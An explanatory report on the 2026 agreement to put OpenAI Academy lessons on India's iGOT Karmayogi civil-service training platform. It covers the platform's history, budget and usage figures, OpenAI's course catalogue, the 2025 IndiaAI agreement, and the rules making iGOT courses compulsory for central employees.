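# The October 2026 agreement between Karmayogi Bharat and OpenAI on AI training for India's civil services

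## The agreement in outline and the training platform behind it, 2020 to 2024

On 21 October 2026, Karmayogi Bharat, a not-for-profit company owned by the Indian government, and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced a memorandum of understanding (MoU) on AI training for India's civil services. An MoU records what two parties intend to do together and usually can't be enforced as a contract. Under this one, material from OpenAI Academy, the company's programme of free AI lessons and events, is to appear on iGOT Karmayogi (Integrated Government Online Training), India's training platform for government employees. Rediff's *Karmayogi Bharat And OpenAI Partner For AI Capacity Building In Civil Services* (2026) says the training is meant for both central and state government employees, and cites Pragya Misra of OpenAI India on the platform's potential to build practical AI skills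 among 17 million employees. The announcement, which also ran in Odisha Diary's *Karmayogi Bharat and OpenAI Collaborate to Advance Future-Ready Capacity Building* (2026), linked the agreement to Mission Karmayogi, the national programme for training government employees that India's Cabinet approved in September 2020.

The October 2026 agreement adds lessons to an existing system. Arrangements that India made between 2020 and 2024, before OpenAI was involved, determine who sees a course, who checks it and what an official gets for finishing it.

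### Who counts as a civil servant

In everyday Indian usage, "civil servant" often means an officer of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), a corps of several thousand senior administrators who run districts and head ministries. The IAS is one of three All India Services, alongside the Indian Police Service and the Indian Forest Service. The central government recruits their officers and assigns them to states, and many move between state and central posts during their careers.

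Mission Karmayogi is meant for far more people. It covers all central government civil servants, including contract staff, and any state can choose to join, according to the Department of Personnel & Training's *National Programme for Civil Services Capacity Building (NPCSCB)*. Central employees fall into groups by rank, from Group A (managers and senior professionals) through Group B to Group C, which holds most of the clerical and operating staff. When the World Bank (2022) agreed to lend money for the programme, it put the total number of civil servants nationwide at nearly 18 million, with about two-thirds working for states and local authorities. In 2020 the Cabinet gave a figure of more than two crore (20 million) officials, about 46 lakh (4.6 million) of them central, while organisers of a training drive in 2024 gave the central workforce as "over 30 lakh" (3 million). None of these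 figures comes with a definition that would explain the differences.

The records of that training drive, a "National Learning Week" in October 2024, suggest who the learners are. Four of the week's five top-ranked organisations were regional divisions of Indian Railways, and the fifth was the direct-tax authority. The third most completed course explained the travel passes and discounted tickets that railway staff receive. An AI lesson for "India's civil services" may reach a ministry's top official, but its typical learner is therefore more likely to be someone like a tax inspector or a railway clerk, whose need for the lesson and access to AI tools at work may be quite different from the official's.

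### From rules to roles

The Cabinet's first stated aim was to move personnel management from "rules based" to "roles based". PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves "Mission Karmayogi"*, the decision as published on the prime minister's website, explains this as allocating work by matching officials' competencies to the requirements of each post. In a rules-based system, seniority and branch of service largely determine an official's next post, and training comes at fixed points in a career whatever the post demands. A roles-based system starts with what the person in each job must be able to do.

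The Cabinet adopted a method called the Framework of Roles, Activities and Competencies to work out which courses a job requires. *Learning Development*, a web guide to the method, defines a *position* as a person's place in an organisation and a *role* as a set of related activities, carried out in sequence, that serve one objective. An *activity* is a distinct action within a role, and a *competency* is the mix of attitudes, skills and knowledge that lets someone perform an activity successfully. For example, an officer may hold the position of managing medical supplies for a district. One role in that position is keeping clinics stocked, and one activity in that role is inviting and comparing bids from suppliers. The competencies for that activity include knowing the purchasing rules and being able to judge an offer. If the officer lacks one of these, the framework should point to a course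 that teaches it.

The programme sorts competencies into three kinds. *Behavioural* competencies concern how a person works in any job, such as leadership or communication. *Functional* competencies are skills that many departments share, such as budgeting, procurement or using office software. *Domain* competencies are specialist knowledge of one field, such as tax law or irrigation. A general lesson on using a chatbot to summarise documents would most naturally count as functional, while a course on forecasting crop yields with machine learning would belong to the domain of agriculture. The labels have changed somewhat since 2020. Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched a new Karmayogi Competency Model at the opening of the 2024 learning week. The government says the model is based on Indian traditions of thought as well as the programme's own principles.

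The Cabinet also planned to connect the framework "eventually" with confirmation after probation, deployment, the assignment of work and the notification of vacancies. This matters to any supplier of courses, because officials have more reason to take a course that feeds into their career record than a voluntary one. A later rule put iGOT training into officials' annual appraisals, but up to the end of 2024 the main incentives the government reported were points, certificates and league tables.

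### Three public bodies and a modest budget

Formally, a council under the prime minister heads Mission Karmayogi and approves its training plans. A unit under the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior official, coordinates the work, and three other bodies carry out most of it.

Karmayogi Bharat, the company that signed with OpenAI, owns and operates the iGOT training platform. It is under the administrative control of the Department of Personnel and Training (DoPT), which sets personnel and training rules for central officials. The Capacity Building Commission (CBC), which is responsible for planning, helps ministries get their annual training plans approved, supervises the central training institutes, recommends standards and sets norms for mid-career courses.

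DoPT created the company through an office memorandum dated 21 January 2022, a written instruction from one government department to the others. The memorandum, Department of Personnel & Training's *Setting up of a Special Purpose Vehicle (SPV) namely 'KARMAYOGI BHARAT'* (2022), requires the company to build and manage the platform, obtain courses and have them validated, run supervised tests, control the data the platform collects about its users, and handle complaints. The company also holds the intellectual property in whatever it creates on the government's behalf. The memorandum lets the company buy or make courses, but has no clause on material that an outside supplier continues to own. The company was incorporated on 31 January 2022, according to Capacity Building Commission's *Karmayogi Bharat*.

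The first shareholders were formally two civil servants, a deputy secretary at DoPT with 99% of the shares and another at the home ministry with 1%. But a tax notification reproduced in TMI Blog's *Exemption from specified income U/s 10(46)* describes all the equity as belonging to the President of India, which is how the central government holds shares. The memorandum authorised capital of Rs 40 crore (400 million rupees), of which shareholders have paid in Rs 35 crore, according to the company-data site Paperli's *KARMAYOGI BHARAT*.

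Government is less dominant on the company's board than among its shareholders. The memorandum allows two to eleven directors and named the first two as the head of DoPT and Govind Iyer, a consultant at the executive-search firm Egon Zehnder. *Directors of Karmayogi Bharat*, a page on Tofler, another company-data site, lists ten directors as of about May 2024. Six of them had joined on the same day in September 2022, including Subramanian Ramadorai, a former chief executive of the software company Tata Consultancy Services, and Debjani Ghosh, then head of the technology industry association Nasscom. So, well before its agreement with OpenAI, the company had directors who knew the private technology industry, though nothing public connects any particular director with that agreement.

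Ministries and other central organisations were supposed to pay a yearly subscription for each employee to maintain the platform and its courses. To start the programme, the Cabinet approved Rs 510.86 crore (about 5.1 billion rupees) over the five financial years from 2020-21 to 2024-25, to cover about 46 lakh (4.6 million) central employees. That is roughly 1,100 rupees per employee over the five years, which makes free course material from outside look attractive.

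Actual spending ran well below even this. In a written answer to parliament, published as Department of Personnel & Training's *Mission Karmayogi* (2024), the government gave the figures year by year:

| Financial year | Spending (Rs crore) |
|---|---|
| 2020-21 | 4.34 |
| 2021-22 | 25.79 |
| 2022-23 | 55.69 |
| 2023-24 | 86.19 |
| 2024-25, to 30 November | 50.95 |

The total is about Rs 223 crore, or 44% of the approved amount, with four months of the five years left. Members were assured in the same answer that the programme was using its budget properly. Much of the shortfall is due to a slow start, since the company did not exist until almost the end of the second year.

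The Cabinet expected about US$50 million of the money to come from international lenders. On 27 April 2022 the World Bank approved a loan of US$47 million for competency frameworks, the learning platform, and monitoring and evaluation. The loan was to help train about four million officials, and the Bank's project leader, Vikram Menon, said that the platform should be able to measure how effective the training was. The Asian Development Bank approved a grant worth US$1 million on 7 June 2022 (ADB, 2022). The monitoring site Early Warning System describes the project as expert help for the CBC in preparing training plans.

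Drawing the World Bank money took longer. The Ministry of Finance's *Ongoing Projects Financed by various Agencies* (2023), an answer to parliament covering every foreign loan then running, shows that India signed this one on 22 July 2022 and could draw on it until 31 March 2027. By 29 November 2023 it had drawn US$0.38 million, or 0.81%. The programme had spent well over Rs 85 crore by then, so Indian taxpayers had paid almost the entire cost. A low figure early in a loan can reflect slow paperwork as much as slow work, and the World Bank's ratings would help to distinguish the two. The Bank filed its fifth progress report on 3 December 2024, but the catalogue entry, World Bank's *Disclosable Version of the ISR* (2024), has a notice in place of the document saying that the file is in processing or unavailable.

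### How a course reaches an official

Neither the Cabinet's decision nor the 2022 memorandum contains a full procedure for getting a course onto iGOT, so it has to be inferred from their separate provisions and from how the CBC and the company have worked in practice. Suppose a university has made an introductory course on public procurement.

The Cabinet wanted iGOT to become a marketplace for courses, with suppliers including public training institutes, universities, start-ups and individual experts. If a university offers a course, Karmayogi Bharat can accept it, buy it or commission something similar. Ministries also add their own courses for their staff. Every course is supposed to teach a competency that some post requires, so the university would have to show which one its course teaches.

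The memorandum requires the company to ensure validation "by the relevant parties", which it does not name. The company must also follow any guidelines from the CBC and repeat its quality checks periodically. Some of the reviewers come from outside government. In July 2024, the Department of Personnel and Training's *Request for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited individual subject experts to join a World Bank-funded panel that would review and select iGOT content in seven sectors. A procurement specialist might therefore review the university's course before it was published. Neither the notice nor the memorandum specifies what the reviewers look for, how often they reject a course, or whether they check for a supplier's commercial interest.

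Once accepted, the course goes into the catalogue with a label for the competency it teaches. Any registered employee can then find it, but officials are more likely to take it if someone recommends it to them. The Capacity Building Commission's *Consolidated Report* describes how the organisers of the 2024 learning week drew up a list of recommended courses for each ministry and each officer group, in line with the ministry's annual training plan. These lists are much less specific than the Cabinet's design. A Group B officer who buys medicines and one in the same ministry who drafts replies to parliament would receive the same list, although the framework is meant to distinguish between their jobs.

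The official enrols and works through the material at his or her own pace. The platform then records the completion, issues a certificate and awards "Karma Points", a running score. Ministries and departments are also ranked against one another, which the CBC says has encouraged friendly competition. The company can also run supervised examinations as a separate service, and these are a stricter test than an ordinary certificate. At this point, success for the university's course means a rising number of completions. Nothing in the process so far requires anyone to check whether the official became better at buying after taking the course.

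### What the platform's numbers count

DoPT told parliament that by 6 December 2024 iGOT had more than 49 lakh (4.9 million) users and 1,500 courses. Users had enrolled in courses over 2.7 crore (27 million) times and completed them 1.9 crore (19 million) times. These figures count different things, though officials and companies often quote them side by side as measures of reach.

A *registered user* is a person with an account. Officials usually call such users "onboarded", though they may never have opened a lesson. An *enrolment* is one user signing up for one course, so an official who signs up for ten courses counts as one user and ten enrolments. A *completion* is one user finishing one course. The December totals work out to about five and a half enrolments and just under four completions per user, with seven in ten enrolments ending in a completion. These averages don't show how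 completions are spread across users. The 19 million completions could come from nearly everyone finishing four courses, or from a keen or closely managed minority finishing many more while millions of accounts go unused.

The CBC's report on the learning week of 19 to 27 October 2024 gives the number of people as well as the number of courses, which allows a rare comparison of the two counts.

| | Learning week, October 2024 | Whole platform, to 6 December 2024 |
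|---|---|---|
| People | 7.4 lakh taking part | 49 lakh registered |
| Enrolments | 45.4 lakh | 2.7 crore |
| Completions | 32.5 lakh | 1.9 crore |

The organisers had hoped to engage more than 30 lakh (3 million) central officials. The platform tracked activity by 7.4 lakh (740,000), about a quarter of that number, though it missed some others who attended in person or watched webinars in groups. Participants completed more than four courses each on average, and 4.2 lakh met the week's target of four hours of learning. Even at North Central Railway, the top-ranked organisation, 43% of registered staff met the target.

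The week also shows how much a push from senior leaders can raise the totals. Modi opened the event, ministries competed in the rankings, and daily completions rose to nine times their normal rate, with over 6.2 lakh on 24 October alone. The nine days accounted for about a sixth of all completions on the platform up to that December. The courses were short, since the week's 38.5 lakh hours of learning averaged a little over one hour per completion.

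The course with by far the most completions, over 3 lakh, introduced the government's goal of making India a developed country by 2047. Courses on cleanliness campaigns, conduct rules, sexual harassment at work and a workplace yoga break were also in the top ten, whether people chose them or found them on their lists. No AI course made the top ten, although AI featured among the week's talks. At the end of 2024, iGOT could therefore deliver a short course to hundreds of thousands of people within days if the government wanted it to, but there was little sign yet that large numbers of officials were using it to learn about AI.

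Coverage was also uneven. Most of India's public employees work for states and union territories (the regions that the central government administers more directly), but only about 10.4 lakh of the 49 lakh users did. By the World Bank's estimate of the workforce, that is fewer than one in ten state and local employees. To bring in more, the CBC and Karmayogi Bharat were signing three-way agreements with state governments, 14 of them by December 2024, and employees could register even before their state had signed. Registrations then rose to more than 1.7 crore by July 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Prioritising AI, Digital Skills Training for Civil Servants* (2026). The same figure accompanied the OpenAI announcement three months later. It is a count of accounts, so it measures how many people a new course could reach, most of whom may never open it.

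## OpenAI Academy and OpenAI's first training agreement with India, to June 2025

OpenAI Academy opened to the public in spring 2025 as a website offering free videos, online talks and local events. *OpenAI Academy* (2025), a short notice published that April by Dawson College in Quebec, described the content as "fairly basic introductory videos" that people could apparently watch without registering. OpenAI promised lessons to India only about two months later, when it had much less training to offer than it does now.

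The structured courses came later. In December 2025 OpenAI launched a course called AI Foundations inside ChatGPT, through trials with employers such as Walmart and a few public bodies, including the office of Delaware's governor (OpenAI, 2025). The course was part of a plan to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. On 12 June 2026 the company put AI Foundations on the Academy site, with two follow-up courses on office work. In announcing them, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "we view learning as part of deployment", meaning that it sees the courses partly as a way to help organisations get value from its products sooner.

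### Fourteen courses

By late 2026 the Academy had fourteen courses, which OpenAI lists on a help page. They are free and self-paced, but a learner needs a ChatGPT account to start one. Together they take about 18 hours.

| For | Courses | Time for each | OpenAI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | AI Foundations; Applied AI Foundations; Agents and Workflows | 60–90 minutes | ChatGPT; ChatGPT Work for the third |
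| Developers | Five courses on planning, building and testing AI applications | 30–110 minutes | OpenAI API |
| Programmers | Three courses on coding with AI | 80–100 minutes | Codex |
| Managers | AI Leadership | 180 minutes | None in particular |
| Teachers and students | AI for Educators; AI for College Students | 45 minutes | ChatGPT |

The API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models for a fee, and Codex is OpenAI's tool for writing and checking code. The third office course uses ChatGPT Work to teach people to give tasks to agents, AI programs that carry out several steps on their own.

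Thirteen of the fourteen courses therefore centre on an OpenAI product. The exception is AI Leadership, in which a manager drafts an AI strategy for an organisation. Learners on the other thirteen practise in OpenAI's products, but giving clear instructions and checking the answer are useful habits with any chatbot. The Academy's shorter guides separate general AI knowledge from product training more clearly. The main Academy page lists "AI fundamentals", about how AI works and how to use it responsibly, separately from "Getting started with ChatGPT" and guides to ChatGPT in offices and schools. Karmayogi Bharat could build a fairly neutral introduction to AI from "AI fundamentals", or a product course from the other guides.

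Most of this material appears to be in English. The Hindi version of the same OpenAI page translates the names of most guides but leaves the course titles and descriptions in English. OpenAI's Telugu page also has its course descriptions in English. Translated lessons may exist elsewhere, but an official who reads only Hindi would have trouble choosing a course from the Hindi page.

Each course ends with an optional test of 10 to 20 questions, drawn at random from a bank of 50. A learner who finishes the course and scores at least 80% gets a digital badge, and one who fails can try again with new questions. Passing all the courses in a group, such as the three for office workers, earns a "certificate of completion". OpenAI says neither award is a certification, a term it reserves for a separate, more demanding credential. The badge is still somewhat harder to get than an ordinary iGOT certificate,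 which requires only completing the course.

### What a learner does

AI Foundations is the most likely starting point for an official who has never used a chatbot. According to *AI Foundations*, the entry in Stanford's catalogue of AI courses, learners pick a task they do every week and work through it with ChatGPT. For example, a clerk in a pensions office who writes a weekly summary of delayed cases would tell ChatGPT what the summary is for, supply the background it needs, check the draft for mistakes and then improve the instructions. The course takes about 70 minutes. The badge depends on a test at the end, and OpenAI's description does not mention any marking of the summary.

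An Indian official doing this exercise would need to know which work, if any, may go into ChatGPT. Before the course begins, Stanford's *OpenAI*, an entry on all three office courses, directs staff to a university version of ChatGPT that Stanford has approved for sensitive data.

In the second office course, Applied AI Foundations, learners turn a prompt (the instruction a user types) that has worked once into a routine. They write a plan that sets out which information goes in, which model and tools to use, and where a person must check the result. In the pensions office, the plan might require a supervisor to compare the number of delayed cases with the register before the summary goes out. In Agents and Workflows, learners hand such a routine to an agent, limit what it may do and review what it produces.

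A lesson for American government staff gives a better idea of how OpenAI teaches public servants. *ChatGPT for Government 101* (Petzold, Oliphant and Sperry, 2025) aims to build "comfort and confidence" with the product. The accompanying *ChatGPT for Government 101 Webcast Resource Guide* divides the recording into timed segments with prompts to copy. In one segment of about two and a half minutes, the learner asks ChatGPT to find the day's cybersecurity headlines and summarise them in five points with links. In the next, of similar length, ChatGPT drafts an office procedure for answering public-records requests, with deadlines and legal references. An earlier version of the guide used a short story for this exercise. The newer version is closer to office work but also riskier, because a wrong deadline or legal reference in an official procedure could do real harm, and such a short demonstration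 leaves little time to check them.

### Material for government staff

The lesson belongs to a large collection that OpenAI has written for government employees in the United States. A follow-up, ChatGPT for Government 102, covers data analysis, long research tasks and agents. The collection also includes ready-made prompts for leaders, programme analysts and IT staff, and guides to performance reviews and freedom-of-information requests. A guide for army mechanics appeared on the OpenAI community page for American officials in September 2026.

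Much of this material would need rewriting for India. The procurement articles, for example, cover a recent overhaul of American federal purchasing rules, while Indian officials buy under India's General Financial Rules. The general advice would carry over more easily. One recent online session in OpenAI's *Government (United States)* taught a lesson that Indian ministries could use almost unchanged. It showed officials how to judge whether an AI trial had been worthwhile by recording how long a task took before the trial, then counting both the time saved and the time spent on human review.

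The audience for the American material is small compared with iGOT's 17 million account holders. The community has 2,340 members, and the page for the 101 lesson listed about 3,200 views for its sequel. If one in a thousand iGOT account holders opened a lesson, that would be about 17,000 people, roughly five times the number of views.

OpenAI has much less on its page for Indian learners. Its *India* community has 3,998 members, and the page offers a recording of a technical workshop and two videos on using ChatGPT to create content. The first video teaches four parts of a good prompt: role, task, context and constraints. An official could adapt the method by asking ChatGPT to act as a grievance officer (role) and draft a reply (task) to a pensioner whose payment failed because of a wrong account number (context), in under 150 words (constraints). But OpenAI addresses the first video to content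 creators, marketers, students and professionals, and the second to people writing material such as YouTube scripts. The page has no lesson specifically for civil servants.

### The skills the government had already named

Before it signed anything with OpenAI, India's government published its own list of the AI skills officials need. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology introduced this AI competency framework, *Empowering Public Sector Leadership* (2025), on 6 March 2025, according to *Government proposes dedicated AI governance board to oversee application approvals*. The ministry consulted Karmayogi Bharat, among other organisations.

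The framework divides officials into three levels. In central ministries, the top level includes secretaries and joint secretaries, who approve projects and budgets. Directors and deputy secretaries, in the middle, manage projects and suppliers. The third level runs from under secretaries down to assistant section officers and project staff. For each level the ministry describes skills under the same three headings as Mission Karmayogi:

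- **Behavioural:** All officials need innovative thinking, systems thinking, curiosity, adaptability, collaboration, attention to citizens' needs, and integrity. The upper two levels also need leadership skills such as weighing evidence before a decision.
- **Functional:** These include AI literacy and the buying of AI systems.
- **Domain:** A transport official, for example, should understand traffic-management systems and predictive tools for road safety.

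The framework and OpenAI's courses overlap most on AI literacy, which the ministry defines as the ability to understand and critically evaluate AI, work with it and use it as a tool. Officials at the top level should know what AI can and can't do and how it might affect policy. Junior officials should know the common terms, be able to gather data and prepare reports for AI projects, and recognise the risk of bias. AI Foundations teaches some of this, especially how to use AI as a tool and make a habit of reviewing its output.

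Most of the framework, however, concerns officials who commission, buy or supervise AI systems, while OpenAI's office courses are for people improving their own daily work. The ministry wants officials to compare an AI system with cheaper non-AI alternatives before choosing it. It notes that India's purchasing rules have no specific provisions for AI, so officials have to write clear requirements and keep a record of how a supplier trained and tested its system. Under the framework, mid-level officials should be able to negotiate data ownership and liability. The ministry lists dependence on a single supplier among the drawbacks of buying a finished product.

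None of the Academy's fourteen courses is mainly about buying AI. Its procurement articles for American officials mostly deal with using ChatGPT to research a market or check a document, not with buying AI. AI Leadership comes closest to what the ministry wants from senior officials because it covers governance and planning. An official who completed all three office courses could still be unprepared to assess a bid from an AI company, including OpenAI.

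iGOT already had some AI courses of its own. The framework points officials to lessons there on machine learning, disaster management, healthcare and agriculture, and also recommends free courses from foreign universities and training companies. By July 2026 the platform had 218 courses on AI and other emerging technologies, Deccan Chronicle reported.

### The agreement of 5 June 2025

OpenAI signed its first training agreement with India in June 2025, three months after the ministry introduced the framework. The agreement was with the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's AI programme, which the same ministry oversees. It launched OpenAI Academy India, the Academy's first expansion outside the United States.

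The signing took place at an evening event in New Delhi. OpenAI's event page, *Future Skills for India*, listed 15 minutes of product demonstrations near the start and half an hour for speeches and the signing. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said that the latest AI tools "must be made widely accessible" so that Indian start-ups and researchers could build faster. Daily Excelsior's *OpenAI, IndiaAI launch OpenAI Academy to drive AI learning across India* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped to help more people "gain the confidence and skills to use AI meaningfully".

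*OpenAI Academy launched in India in partnership with IndiaAI Mission* (Kumar, 2025) includes a photograph of Kwon with the signed document beside Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the ministry. Singh was also the first-named author of the competency framework, but neither news report links the promised lessons to that framework. Pragya Misra, who spoke for OpenAI about the October 2026 agreement, was also on the list of speakers.

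The main promise for civil servants was that OpenAI would supply lessons for iGOT, first in English and Hindi and later in four more Indian languages. Neither report gives a deadline, the number of lessons or the names of the four languages.

OpenAI and the IndiaAI Mission could not keep this promise by themselves. Courses reach iGOT through Karmayogi Bharat, the company that runs the platform, which comes under the personnel department (DoPT), not the IT ministry. Neither report names Karmayogi Bharat or DoPT as a party, and the event's list of speakers included nobody from either. Their absence may be one reason OpenAI signed a second agreement in October 2026, this time directly with Karmayogi Bharat, but neither party has said so publicly.

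### What became of the promises

The evidence of delivery is patchy. OpenAI's India page may not list the results of all the company's work with Indian partners.

| Promise in June 2025 | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lessons on iGOT | Public sources do not settle it |
| Lessons on the IndiaAI Mission's FutureSkills portal | No record on OpenAI's India page |
| Webinars, and workshops in six cities | One workshop recording, with no sign of the six-city programme |
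| Hackathons in seven states, reaching about 25,000 students | Three events on the India page, all dated June 2025 |
| A trip to an OpenAI developer conference abroad for hackathon winners | No record on the India page |
| Up to US$100,000 in API credits for 50 start-ups or fellows | No record on the India page |
| Support for training one million teachers | A programme for educators, but no published count of teachers trained |

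The three hackathons listed on the page took place in Delhi, Tamil Nadu and Rajasthan. OpenAI called them "buildathons" and ran them with the Indian training company NxtWave. The page gives no attendance figures, so it doesn't show how close OpenAI came to 25,000 students.

Two of the promises were unclear from the start. One was the offer of API credits, which let a start-up use OpenAI's models without paying until the credits run out. It is unclear from the news reports whether the 50 recipients were to share US$100,000, an average of US$2,000 each, or could each claim the full amount, which would make the offer worth up to US$5 million.

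Reports also differ on the number of teachers. ETV Bharat put it at 100,000, while Daily Excelsior and Kumar's article put it at one million. The larger number is probably right, because two outlets reported it and one of them was carrying a news agency's account of the official release. Later in 2025 OpenAI started a Learning Accelerator to give Indian educators AI tools and training, and put US$500,000 into research on learning with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Unveils Learning Accelerator, India-First Initiative; Partners with IIT Madras, Others*. This was a step towards the promise, but it doesn't show how many teachers OpenAI reached.

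For civil servants, the most important question is whether any OpenAI lessons appeared on iGOT in the 16 months between the two agreements. There is reason to doubt that many did. According to the October 2026 announcement in Odisha Diary, Academy resources "will be made available" through the platform, which could describe either a first delivery or an addition to a few existing lessons.

The other reason is that in late 2026 organisations still couldn't load Academy courses into their own learning systems, such as iGOT. OpenAI said it was preparing packages in SCORM, a standard format that lets one learning system run a course made for another, but gave no date. OpenAI could have supplied separate videos or made a special version for India, or iGOT could have linked to the Academy's site. With a link, however, officials would have needed ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI's contractor would have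 recorded their progress, so iGOT would have needed another way to find out who had finished. The publication dates in iGOT's catalogue would be the best evidence of whether it had any OpenAI lessons before October 2026.

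## Compulsory courses and the growth of AI training, July 2025 to September 2026

On 4 July 2025, a month after OpenAI signed its agreement with the IndiaAI Mission, DoPT made iGOT courses compulsory for central government employees. Until then, most officials who did not use the platform missed out on little more than Karma Points. Under the new rule, an employee's training record goes into the Annual Performance Appraisal Report (APAR), a yearly assessment by superiors.

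The idea was at least a year old. In mid-2024 the prime minister discussed "suitable incentives" for using iGOT with the secretaries who head central ministries. That July the telecom department sent its staff an order titled *Incentivization of iGOT courses through APAR assessments* (2024). DoPT's memorandum extended the link with appraisals to the whole central government.

### Who has to take the courses

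DoPT attached the July memorandum to a later order, *Extension of last date for Completion of Mandatory Courses and Comprehensive Assessment* (2026). The rule covers all central government employees and all officers of the All India Services, including those working for states. Every year they must finish at least half of the courses prescribed for their level and pass the Comprehensive Assessment. Ministries choose the courses for their own staff, and the authority that manages each All India Service chooses them for its officers posted to the states.

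The rule doesn't cover most iGOT users. Contract staff usually have no APAR, so it doesn't apply to them unless their ministry decides otherwise. It doesn't cover state employees either, though states can make their own rules. Uttar Pradesh, for example, requires education staff to complete at least two of six listed courses, on subjects such as teaching methods and stress management, according to Free Press Journal's *UP Education Department Staff Must Complete 2 Mission Karmayogi Courses*.

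It is less clear whether the courses were compulsory for employees of public companies and autonomous bodies. DoPT's order, *Mandatory consumption of APAR linked courses on iGOT Karmayogi Platform* (2026), only allows ministries to extend the rule to these bodies and encourages their employees to use iGOT. But The Secretariat's *Centre Expands APAR-Linked iGOT Training to PSUs*, which quotes the order, reported that the government had made the courses compulsory for these employees as well.

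Even if all 30 to 46 lakh central employees have accounts, the rule applies to only 18% to 27% of iGOT's 1.7 crore users. For everyone else, a new AI course on the platform is voluntary unless a state or an employer requires it.

### Six courses and a test

In guidelines of 29 August 2025, DoPT (2025) told ministries to prescribe at least six courses for each level of staff. Each course must last 30 minutes or more and end with a test. The ministry picks at least three of these courses as the basis for the Comprehensive Assessment, and employees must finish those before they can take the assessment.

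The order in which an official takes the courses therefore matters. Suppose a ministry prescribes six courses for its section officers and bases the assessment on three of them. An officer who takes those three first has completed half the list and has only the assessment left, while one who starts with the other three must take all six before sitting the assessment. The minimum under the rule is three half-hour courses and a one-hour test, or two and a half hours a year.

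The same conditions would apply to anything OpenAI supplies. The Academy's full courses are long enough and could go on a ministry's list if the iGOT version ends with a test, but a ten-minute demonstration of ChatGPT would not qualify.

DoPT can also prescribe a course itself, without going through the ministries. In January 2026, its *Mandatory completion of “Outreach & Communication for Viksit Bharat” Course* (2026) made that course compulsory for deputy secretaries and everyone above them. *Viksit Bharat* means "developed India". DoPT could make an AI course compulsory in the same way, though no such order appears to be public.

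The assessment has 48 to 50 questions in four sections. The guidelines give this example:

| | Easy | Medium | Difficult | Higher-order thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 18 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Marks for each question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Marks available | 18 | 28 | 30 | 24 |
| Marks needed to pass | 9 | 14 | 15 | 12 |

Candidates need half the marks in every section. Someone who answered all the easy and medium questions correctly, but no others, would score 46 out of 100 and fail. The questions are supposed to be about applying knowledge at work, and must differ from those in the courses' own tests.

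Other features make the test easier. Wrong answers carry no penalty, and a candidate who fails can try nine more times. The APAR shows only whether the employee has passed, not how many times they failed. Ministries draw the questions from a bank of 200 to 300, so someone who used all ten attempts would answer up to 500 questions and see many of them more than once. The guidelines do not mention supervision.

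DoPT recommends that ministries ask their own training institutes to write the assessment questions. It also allows ministries to use the organisation that made the course, or to ask Karmayogi Bharat for help with AI-generated questions. If a ministry based its assessment partly on an OpenAI lesson, OpenAI could therefore write official test questions on how to use its own product.

### How the result reaches the appraisal

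A ministry's iGOT administrator enters the list of courses as a "training plan", switches on a setting that marks them as appraisal courses, and assigns the plan to particular posts. The courses then appear on the iGOT page of each official whose profile shows one of those posts, so someone who has changed jobs and not updated the profile may see the wrong courses or none.

When the official finishes a course or passes the assessment, SPARROW, the government's online appraisal system, automatically collects the result from iGOT by matching email addresses. On 3 March 2026, four weeks before the first deadline, DoPT reminded employees to use the same address on both systems. Employees whose results did not arrive could fetch them by entering their iGOT email address or mobile number in SPARROW, according to the notice, which the union territory of Puducherry passed on in its *Instructions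 regarding updation of Email ID on SPARROW and iGOT Karmayogi Portal* (2026).

The results appear in the part of the APAR where employees report on their own year. The officers who write, review and accept the appraisal can see them. DoPT told employees that the results have no "direct bearing" on the APAR score, but a strict superior might still hold unfinished courses against an employee.

In December 2025, members of parliament asked whether the government had systematically linked iGOT training to promotion. In the written answer, published as DoPT's *iGOT Mission Karmayogi Platform* (2025), the minister of state for personnel, Jitendra Singh, gave figures on users, courses and languages but did not say whether it had.

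### The first year's results

Employees originally had until 31 March 2026 to meet both requirements. By 7 April, about 56% had finished three or more appraisal courses and about 18% had completed the Comprehensive Assessment, according to DoPT's *Completion of Mandatory Courses and Comprehensive Assessment on iGOT Karmayogi platform* (2026). DoPT called the assessment figure "significantly low".

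If both percentages refer to the same group of employees, at least 38% had finished three courses but not the assessment. The figure should be close to 38%, because nobody can sit the assessment without finishing the courses it covers. In a central workforce of 30 lakh, that would be about 11 lakh (1.1 million) people. DoPT did not say whether it was counting the whole workforce or only employees whose ministries had uploaded a training plan.

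DoPT also gave no reason for the gap. Some officials may have taken the three courses that their assessment did not cover, and others may have failed or put off the test. Ministries were supposed to have their assessments online by mid-November 2025, and any ministry that was late would have left its staff less time to take the test.

DoPT moved the deadline three times:

- On 18 March it extended the date from 31 March to 30 April.
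- On 27 April it allowed another month, to 31 May, in DoPT's *Completion of Mandatory Courses on iGOT* (2026). Ministries and state governments had asked for more time because many employees were on election duty.
- On 25 May it moved the date to 30 June, to fit a new timetable for appraisals, in DoPT's *Further extension of deadline for completion of mandatory courses and Comprehensive Assessment* (2026).

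In each case, employees who had to submit their self-appraisal earlier, or chose to, had less time. The extensions probably raised both percentages, but no final figures for 2025-26 appear to be public. Singh described the rule in an answer to parliament that August but did not say how many employees had complied.

The rule for 2026-27 may be stricter than the previous year's, which required half the courses. Government of Puducherry's *iGOT Karmayogi* (2026), issued on 1 September, requires the territory's All India Services officers to complete "all courses" identified for them, along with the assessment, before 31 March 2027. It cites a DoPT letter of 14 August, but Puducherry may have summarised that letter loosely. The note also covers only All India Services officers, so the requirement for other central employees remains unclear.

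### Courses finished in seconds

Some officials were clicking through courses before DoPT issued its memorandum in July 2025. In June, PO Tools Blog, a website for postal workers, published *Instructions to Prevent Misuse of Karmayogi Bharat Platform and Ensure Meaningful Learnings* (2025), an official instruction that appears to come from the postal department. A check on a few learners had found that they completed several courses in under 20 seconds, although some of those courses were more than 20 minutes long.

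The instruction shows that iGOT could, in at least some courses, record a completion when the learner could not have watched the lesson, but it does not show how common the practice was. The department responded by asking regional managers to forbid it and to stress the value of real engagement. It is not publicly known whether Karmayogi Bharat has since changed the software to prevent it.

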